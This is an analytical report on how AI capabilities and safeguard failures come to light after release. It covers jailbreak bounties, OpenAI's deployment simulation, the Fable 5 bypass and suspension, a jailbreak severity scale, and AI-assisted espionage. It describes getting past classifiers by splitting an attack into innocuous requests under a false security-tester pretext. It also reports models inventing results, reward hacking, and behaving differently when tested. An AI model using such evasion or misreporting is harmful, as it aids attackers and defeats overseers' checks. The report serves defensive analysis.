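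People have also held contests for finding bad behaviour. Entrants to the *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) submitted a prompt and a simulated computer environment, which the organisers used to test an agent based on o3. An AI judge screened the results before people chose the winners. Entrants could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria, so a winning entry shows that o3 could misbehave in a particular way but not how often it would do so unprompted.

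### Bounties for jailbreaks

Developers' own bounties mostly look for jailbreaks, so they test safeguards more than abilities.

Anthropic has published results from two rounds with a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first, in which 183 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten questions, and nobody found one. Willison was disappointed with that standard, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying weakness.

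The second round was open to the public for a week in February 2025 and had eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

The second result shouldn't have been a surprise. By the rule of three, if none of 183 people succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the share who could is 3/183, or about 1.6%. At that limit, five or six of 339 people would succeed. The calculation assumes that both groups were equally skilled and faced equally strong safeguards, which may not be true, but two months without a universal jailbreak was still weaker evidence than it seemed.

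These programmes differ in whether they start early enough to protect the released system. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it hadn't yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications after GPT‑5 was in use. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a similar bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). OpenAI's broader *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks and leaves them to private campaigns like these. Private campaigns keep dangerous methods out of public view, but they also lose some of the variety that makes a crowd useful.

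### A model that invents the tests

Another model can substitute for a crowd at lower cost. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one model, the "scientist", devise tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new one and writes code to score it. A filter discards the proposal if it is too similar to an existing task. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times with chain-of-thought prompting, and the program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

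With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about ten cents per task. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores (F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic scores were somewhat too high, and reviewers agreed with them less on the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability.

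Lu and colleagues present one of GPT-4o's answers as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The model had to describe a solid object from three flat views, and the side view showed a rectangle with a triangle on top. It answered that the object was a square pyramid, which seems to leave out the block underneath.

About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the scientist and proposed tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873, many in areas that GPT-4o had not suggested, such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. This supports the theory that several different searchers find more than a single searcher does by working longer.

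Lu and colleagues did not check whether their tasks predicted anything that users later found. GPT-4o had been public for nine months by then, so they could have compared their tasks with what users had found. The tasks were limited to text and a single reply, which would have excluded any that involved agents or photographs.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests a new model on the variety of messages that real users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how it takes conversations with an older model, stops each one after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. This is the only method here with a record of forecasts that OpenAI compared with what happened after release.

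Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation was worse at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. But developers most need to know about the categories that change substantially, and the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of those 11.

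OpenAI also searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not on its list. It concluded that such a search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though by then its researchers knew what to look for. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and a search of roughly 700,000 real replies found none.

The method's main advantage is realism. When OpenAI had a model guess whether transcripts came from tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. Replayed conversations therefore give a model fewer chances to recognise a test and change its behaviour. Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an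 average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model can't safely send real emails or change real files. OpenAI gave a second model a copy of the relevant code and records of earlier tool use, and had it simulate the tools' responses. A third model could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. Companies that build customer-service agents have the same problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught agents failing to use their tools. The system replaces any tool that could change something with an imitation, so it doesn't test the real tools' delays and side effects.

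A replay is also limited to what people asked the previous model. OpenAI left out API traffic, where many scaffolds run. It also left out conversations with attached files, which would probably exclude the holiday photographs that made o3's skill famous. Because a replay uses a sample of conversations, it will miss most of the rarest failures.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

All these methods search more widely than a fixed benchmark, but each still needs a task or a sign of success specified in advance. Fine-tuning needs correct answers, a hacking contest needs a hidden string, and a bounty needs a list of forbidden questions. Lu and colleagues let a model choose the tasks, but that model has to write a scoring rule for each task before the model being tested attempts it.

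OpenAI's search for unlisted misbehaviour comes closest to an exception, because nobody has to name the behaviour beforehand. But the search targets misbehaviour, and a new skill may look harmless. For example, an auditor would have had no reason to flag GPT-3 for adding numbers correctly.

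## Safeguard failures found after release

Safeguards are easier to test than unknown abilities because the developer has already decided which requests the model should refuse. The developer has usually measured what the model can do with the safeguards off, but may still not know whether users can get past them. When someone does, the failure is easy to recognise, but it can be hard to tell how much it matters. In June 2026, a disagreement over how serious one such failure was kept Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

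### Ten minutes, then seven hours

In ChatGPT's first year, users openly shared jailbreaks, which others could copy without understanding why they worked. *Do Anything Now* (2023) is a study of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, rather than ones researchers had designed.

Professional testers have since timed the search for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer forbidden biology questions. The first search took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new method.

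The improvement is about fortyfold, but it appears to come from one search of each system. If a search is equally likely to succeed in each minute it continues, two equally well-defended systems would produce search times that differ by a factor of 39 or more about one time in twenty, so the times alone are barely enough to rule out luck. The need for a new method is better evidence that the second system's defences were stronger.

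Seven hours is still only about a day's work for an expert, though the institute expects a novice would need far longer. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the information the jailbreaks extracted was nearly as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Progress was also uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards outside biology were often much easier to break. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it.

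By 2026 developers were automating the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a widely used AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep searching after release, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so companies don't rely on refusals alone.

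### How Anthropic prepared Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff then spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

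One of the main safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. In cybersecurity this is difficult because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A company checking its own code for flaws may type the same request as a criminal looking for a way in. Anthropic later published the categories it uses:

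| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
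| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The precautionary blocking is what Anthropic calls a safety margin. In simplified form, a classifier gives each request x a danger score r(x) and blocks the request if

r(x) > θ.

Lowering the threshold θ blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work. A jailbreak lowers a request's score by making the request look safer. If the margin is wide, a slightly effective jailbreak will only get probably harmless requests through, while a request to build an attack will still score above θ and be blocked. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained.

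The company said at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to limit what other jailbreaks could get a model to do. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks that succeeded.

### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The discovery lag, counted from public release, was at most three days.

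Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and was a Project Glasswing partner, so it is hardly an ordinary user. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times, reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the findings before its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on the Friday. Jassy reportedly raised broader concerns about the most advanced models, without focusing particularly on Anthropic.

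At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day, Anthropic received a government order to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

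The letter gave no specific details of the danger, and Anthropic said that day that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had used this power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

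The order was particularly surprising because agencies in the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days before release, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. An executive order signed earlier that month gave the government no way to stop a model's release.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Because he based the decision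 on these commitments, it doesn't show that officials had come to regard the bypass as harmless.

### The dispute over what the bypass exposed

The administration called the order a national security measure. Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the most advanced models. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of such models to nuclear weapons.

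There was a case for acting quickly even if Amazon's examples weren't dangerous in themselves. Anthropic had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, and it relied on safeguards to keep comparable abilities from Fable 5's users. Outsiders got past those safeguards within days. An official who didn't yet know how far the method reached could reasonably have wanted the model withdrawn until someone found out.

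Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor because it had unlocked only the kind of routine defensive work that the safety margin blocks as a precaution. The company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models that were already available. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also said that other public models could find these flaws without any bypass.

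This is good evidence about the examples in the report but weaker evidence about the method. A technique that found simple flaws in one piece of software might find harder ones in another. As with a capability test, the absence of a dangerous result may only reflect what people tried. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe any attempts to use the technique on other software or explain how much help the weaker models received. Such help had made a great difference when AISLE tested small models in April.

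Anthropic's account also became less reassuring in one respect. On 12 June, the company described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of them. Writing exploits belongs to the high-risk category that Anthropic wants its classifiers to block, so judged by the type of task, the safeguards should have stopped it. But if eight other models could write the same code, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one judges the bypass by the type of task or by whether it gave attackers a new capability.

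Most outside experts whom journalists quoted sided with Anthropic on the order. The headline of Ma (2026), *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She had read the Amazon findings, which Anthropic showed her, and thought the researchers had only obtained help that defenders need. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said that developers can't fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. She also thought export controls were a poor tool for the purpose because they kept allied governments from using the models for defence.

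Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports a less sympathetic view from Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher. Girnus argued that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect that "eventually a government takes you at your word". This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic had promoted Mythos, and it helps explain why officials took a bypass so seriously. But Girnus did not claim that this bypass was dangerous, and he noted that earlier attempts to restrict exports of software, such as encryption software in the 1990s, had generally failed.

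Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the order didn't apply to OpenAI's comparable models. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The administration denied any connection to the earlier dispute, though Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests officials' concerns extended beyond one company.

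### The new filter and its cost

During the suspension, a US official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the standoff. Security experts expected the fix to take weeks, and said someone could still find another jailbreak afterward. In a little over two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

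A 99% block rate offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If 1% of attempts succeed independently, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects that the few answers that get through won't be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring would have a hundred suspicious requests to detect rather than one. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a modified version might succeed more often.

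The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't give a rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra blocking. Even a small increase can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If users made ten million harmless coding requests a day, blocking one more in every thousand would stop an extra 10,000 requests daily.

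When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the repair inconvenienced honest users without denying attackers anything in Amazon's report. The repair improves security only if the technique could have got something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 can't provide, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it could.

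A developer can also relax a filter that proves too strict. Anthropic later narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless requests.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed the confusion partly on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

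Anthropic bases the rating on four measures:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
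| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Call the four scores C, B, W and D. If C is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total

C + B + W + D

determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

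Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 in software that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Breadth would be zero if the technique revealed only this one flaw, but assessors could raise the final level because the flaw was critical, hard to find and widespread.

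Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell again. The model has done the same thing as in the previous case, but every security scanner already detects the flaw, so an attacker gains nothing from it. C is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works the first time.

Anthropic rates jailbreaks on a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4. For example, it gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a harmless database exercise of the sort found in common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

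If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the bypass that led to the suspension would also be CJS-0. Someone who thought the technique could uncover flaws that only Mythos can find would score it high on capability gain and might place it at a much higher level. The scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

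Anthropic also has an interest in a scale that rates its own incident so low. Because the scale measures danger against what other models can do, a jailbreak's rating falls as rivals release equally capable models, even though an attacker can still do as much damage with it. If several companies had models with the same dangerous ability, poor safeguards on one could make protecting the others seem unimportant. A rating can also rise, because a secret technique scores higher for discoverability once someone publishes it. Each rating therefore needs a date and a later review.

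Security teams have faced similar problems with ordinary software flaws, which they have rated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from that experience.

Working out how much capability the bypass added was the slow part in June. Amazon's researchers found the gap within days of the release, but Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing it. Anthropic had said on the first day that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, but it didn't publish results for the other models until 30 June. A shared scale can't replace those comparisons, but developers could do some of them before a release by recording how well weaker public models perform the tasks that the new model's filters are supposed to block. When someone reported a bypass, the developer would already know whether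 it gave an attacker anything new, at least for the tasks they had tested.

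## Does the warning come in time?

Fable 5's bypass was repaired three weeks after its discovery, which is quick for regulators or software companies, but whether that is quick enough depends on the danger. A warning comes in time if the find is public, people understand it, and someone acts on it before the ability causes serious harm or appears in a model that anyone can download, after which it can't be recalled.

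Let D be the discovery lag, R the further time until people establish what the find means, and A the time they then take to act. Let W be the time from the model's release to the first serious harm, or to the release of a downloadable model with the same ability, whichever comes first. The warning is in time if

D + R + A < W.

Having more users mainly shortens D. It has less effect on R and A, which depend on whether anyone is watching and has the authority to respond.

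### From release to response

| Case | Release | First known demonstration | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, step-by-step reasoning | June 2020 (API) | July 2020 | October 2021 to January 2022 | Training on written reasoning, standard by 2023 |
| GPT-4, agents | 14 March 2023 | Before release, by ARC | March 2023, in the system card | More formal tests later in 2023 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, chess | September 2023 | 18 September 2023 | Later tests over hundreds of games | None needed |
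| GPT-4 Turbo, software repair | November 2023 | April to June 2024 | At once, as benchmark scores | OpenAI tested GPT-4o with public scaffolds in 2024 |
| o3, locating photographs | 16 April 2025 | By 18 April 2025 | Within days, in the press | OpenAI answered reporters' questions |
| Claude Code, espionage | Model not named | By mid-September 2025, by attackers | Late September 2025 | Bans in September, public report in November |
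| Claude Mythos Preview, exploits | 7 April 2026, restricted | Before release, by Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Access for selected defenders only |
| Claude Fable 5, bypass | 9 June 2026 | By 12 June 2026 | Disputed until 30 June | Suspension on 12 June, new filter by 1 July |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The 4chan posts about GPT-3 may be older than the first dated tweets, and Amazon's researchers could have found their bypass on any day up to 12 June. The date of the espionage case is the least certain, because Anthropic hasn't said when the attackers started or which model they used. Someone may also have made any of these discoveries earlier and kept quiet.

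In the GPT-3 case, the capability took far longer to recognize than to discover, and the delay did no known harm. In the more recent cases, recognition took only days or weeks, probably because developers, journalists and researchers now watch for such finds. Eight assorted cases can't establish a trend, though, and most of them involved abilities that were harmless or that testers already knew about. The espionage case is the only one in which attackers are known to have done serious damage before the developer noticed.

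### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, the policy of releasing gradually stronger models and learning from each. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), the company argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that developers learn best from a tight feedback loop with real use. In 2025 it contrasted this policy with its caution in 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for months. It no longer expected a single sudden leap to very powerful AI, so it thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

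The argument depends on abilities growing gradually. If they do, the first model to show a dangerous ability will show it only weakly, so a surprise will do little harm. Users will find the ability, testers will add it to the abilities they test for, and by the time a model is good enough to do damage, its developer will know what to look for.

A rough formula shows how much time this allows. If the newest model's ability is c, serious harm begins at level H, and the ability grows by g a year, then

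W ≈ (H − c)/g.

If an ability is 40 points short of the harmful level and grows by 10 points a year, developers have four years to notice it. That is enough time even if they take as long as it took to find GPT-3's reasoning ability. If the ability is only 5 points short and grows by 15 points a year, they have four months.

Some evidence supports the second half of the argument, that users' discoveries improve later tests. OpenAI went from asking GPT-3 for immediate answers to testing GPT-4o with the best public scaffolds. It now replays users' conversations with each new model, which it couldn't do if it hadn't released earlier ones. OpenAI earns money from early release, so it has a reason to favour this argument whether or not it's right.

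### When the finder has a reason to keep quiet

Iterative deployment gives the most warning about abilities that hobbyists enjoy showing off, such as playing chess, because the people who discover them usually tell everyone. A criminal who gets a model to break into computers will keep it secret, since publicity would lead the developer to close the account and the victims to fix their systems. To learn about abilities useful mainly to criminals and spies, the developer has to discover the misuse itself or hear of it from a victim.

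The gap between discovering a capability and causing harm with it has also narrowed. GPT-3's arithmetic was many steps away from hurting anyone, but a working exploit written by a model is already much of what an attacker needs. Progress can also be sudden. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing in 2023. A jump that large can take a capability from well below H to well above it from one release to the next, with no weak version for users to find first.

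### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that tests both arguments. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

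The attackers had built a program, called a scaffold, in which one instance of Claude divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to other instances. The scaffold recorded the results and carried the attack from one stage to the next over several days. The hacking tools were mostly open-source ones that security testers also use. Most of the custom work went into connecting them to Claude.

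People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and testing it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work before authorising the attack. Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that work succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

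Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and each small job looked innocent on its own. A filter that scores each request separately has little chance against this method. If the attackers split the attack into requests x₁, …, xₙ, every danger score can stay within the filter's threshold,

r(xᵢ) ≤ θ

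even though anyone who saw all n together would recognise an attack. To catch it, the developer has to look at patterns across many requests. According to Anthropic, it was the sustained activity that eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It published a report in November, about two months after detection. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods, has since added the campaign, which it dates to September 2025. If the campaign began that month, Anthropic noticed it within about two weeks.

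The warning came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. It may have protected some of the others, but outsiders can't tell how many intrusions failed because of the bans rather than because of good defences or passwords that Claude had made up.

The campaign also had a precursor of the kind expected under iterative deployment. In June 2025, Anthropic had identified attackers who used Claude but directed it closely themselves. The company expected such misuse to develop further but was struck by how quickly it did so at scale. The three months between the weaker version and the stronger one were not enough time to stop the campaign.

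### What monitoring caught in 2026

Ten months after publishing that account, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that every kind of attacker it had investigated now worked in a similar way. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then people could download ready-made attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much the same scaffolding.

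| Attackers | What they built | Reported scale | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Agents that rewrote malware whenever security software detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from one | Not given |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | A system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys | Data stolen from about 200 customers of a single software provider | One stolen AI key in use for about three weeks |
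| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Agents that looked for flaws in security products and wrote exploits | About 50 organisations targeted | More than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
| One French-speaking activist | A scanner for exposed AI keys and a search engine for stolen personal data | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | About a month on stolen keys |

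The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, all of which defenders had seen before, but AI let a few people do the work of a team. A release test that checks whether a model can find a new flaw could miss this harm, because the damage came from doing familiar things quickly, with little effort and against many victims at once. Anthropic also notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more AI autonomy didn't always mean more damage.

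Misuse can last at least as long as these durations. They are longest where the attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, because each request then appeared to come from the customer. The French-speaking activist rotated among stolen keys to blend in with normal traffic. Anthropic learned of another operation, a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic, through a tip from outside investigators.

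Monitoring worked better against some influence operations, because their operators used Claude to plan and write material before anyone else saw it. A French advertising agency produced at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic removed its account before the network had built a real audience. Anthropic could see the preparation but not the effects, so it relied on outside research to judge how far the articles had spread.

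Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit copying. This is a mildly encouraging sign for their safeguards, but Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period, and monitoring can miss careful attackers. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. They do show that real attackers had weeks of undisturbed use, long enough to do serious damage.

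### How long open-weight models trail

Anthropic could at least close those accounts. When someone finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, its developer can warn people but can't recall the copies they have already downloaded. Safety therefore depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed ones.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cybersecurity tests. The lag in general ability has been shorter, averaging about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

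AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested them on 70 short hacking tasks and some simulated network attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. CAISI, the US government's testing body, also judged the two models' cyber capabilities to be similar. On the longer attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

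Better training can also shorten the warning time after a model has been assessed. According to statements quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to further training. An accurate assessment of GLM-5.2 in June could still have given a poor idea of what someone with enough computing power could turn it into by August.

A find in a closed model gives defenders six or seven months only under favourable conditions. If the lag is G and people discover the ability D months after release, the time left is

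G − D.

With a lag of six and a half months, a discovery made five weeks after release leaves defenders more than five months to understand the problem and respond. A discovery made after seven months, like the best scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo, leaves them no time.

The ability must also depend on the model itself. If the discovery is a prompt or scaffold that works on many models, people can apply it to open models they already have, and there is no head start. The estimates compare models tested with similar methods, so they are little help in predicting how long a new method would take to spread.

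Finally, defenders have to use the time, and the closed model's safeguards have to stop attackers from using it meanwhile. Even a fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page. Finding a flaw first therefore helps defenders much less if the fix is public before users can install it.

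Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and treated it as risky. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the continuing ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks can be enough to fix a few flaws, but most organisations can't update all their software in that time.

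*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed on protected Claude models. The paper was published for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help with exploit development.

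### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Another Chinese company, Moonshot, tried to weaken its model's hacking ability before release. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept data on general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

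| Model | Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's cuts doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them its score would have been 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3's, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 points). Much of the hacking ability seems to come with general programming skill.

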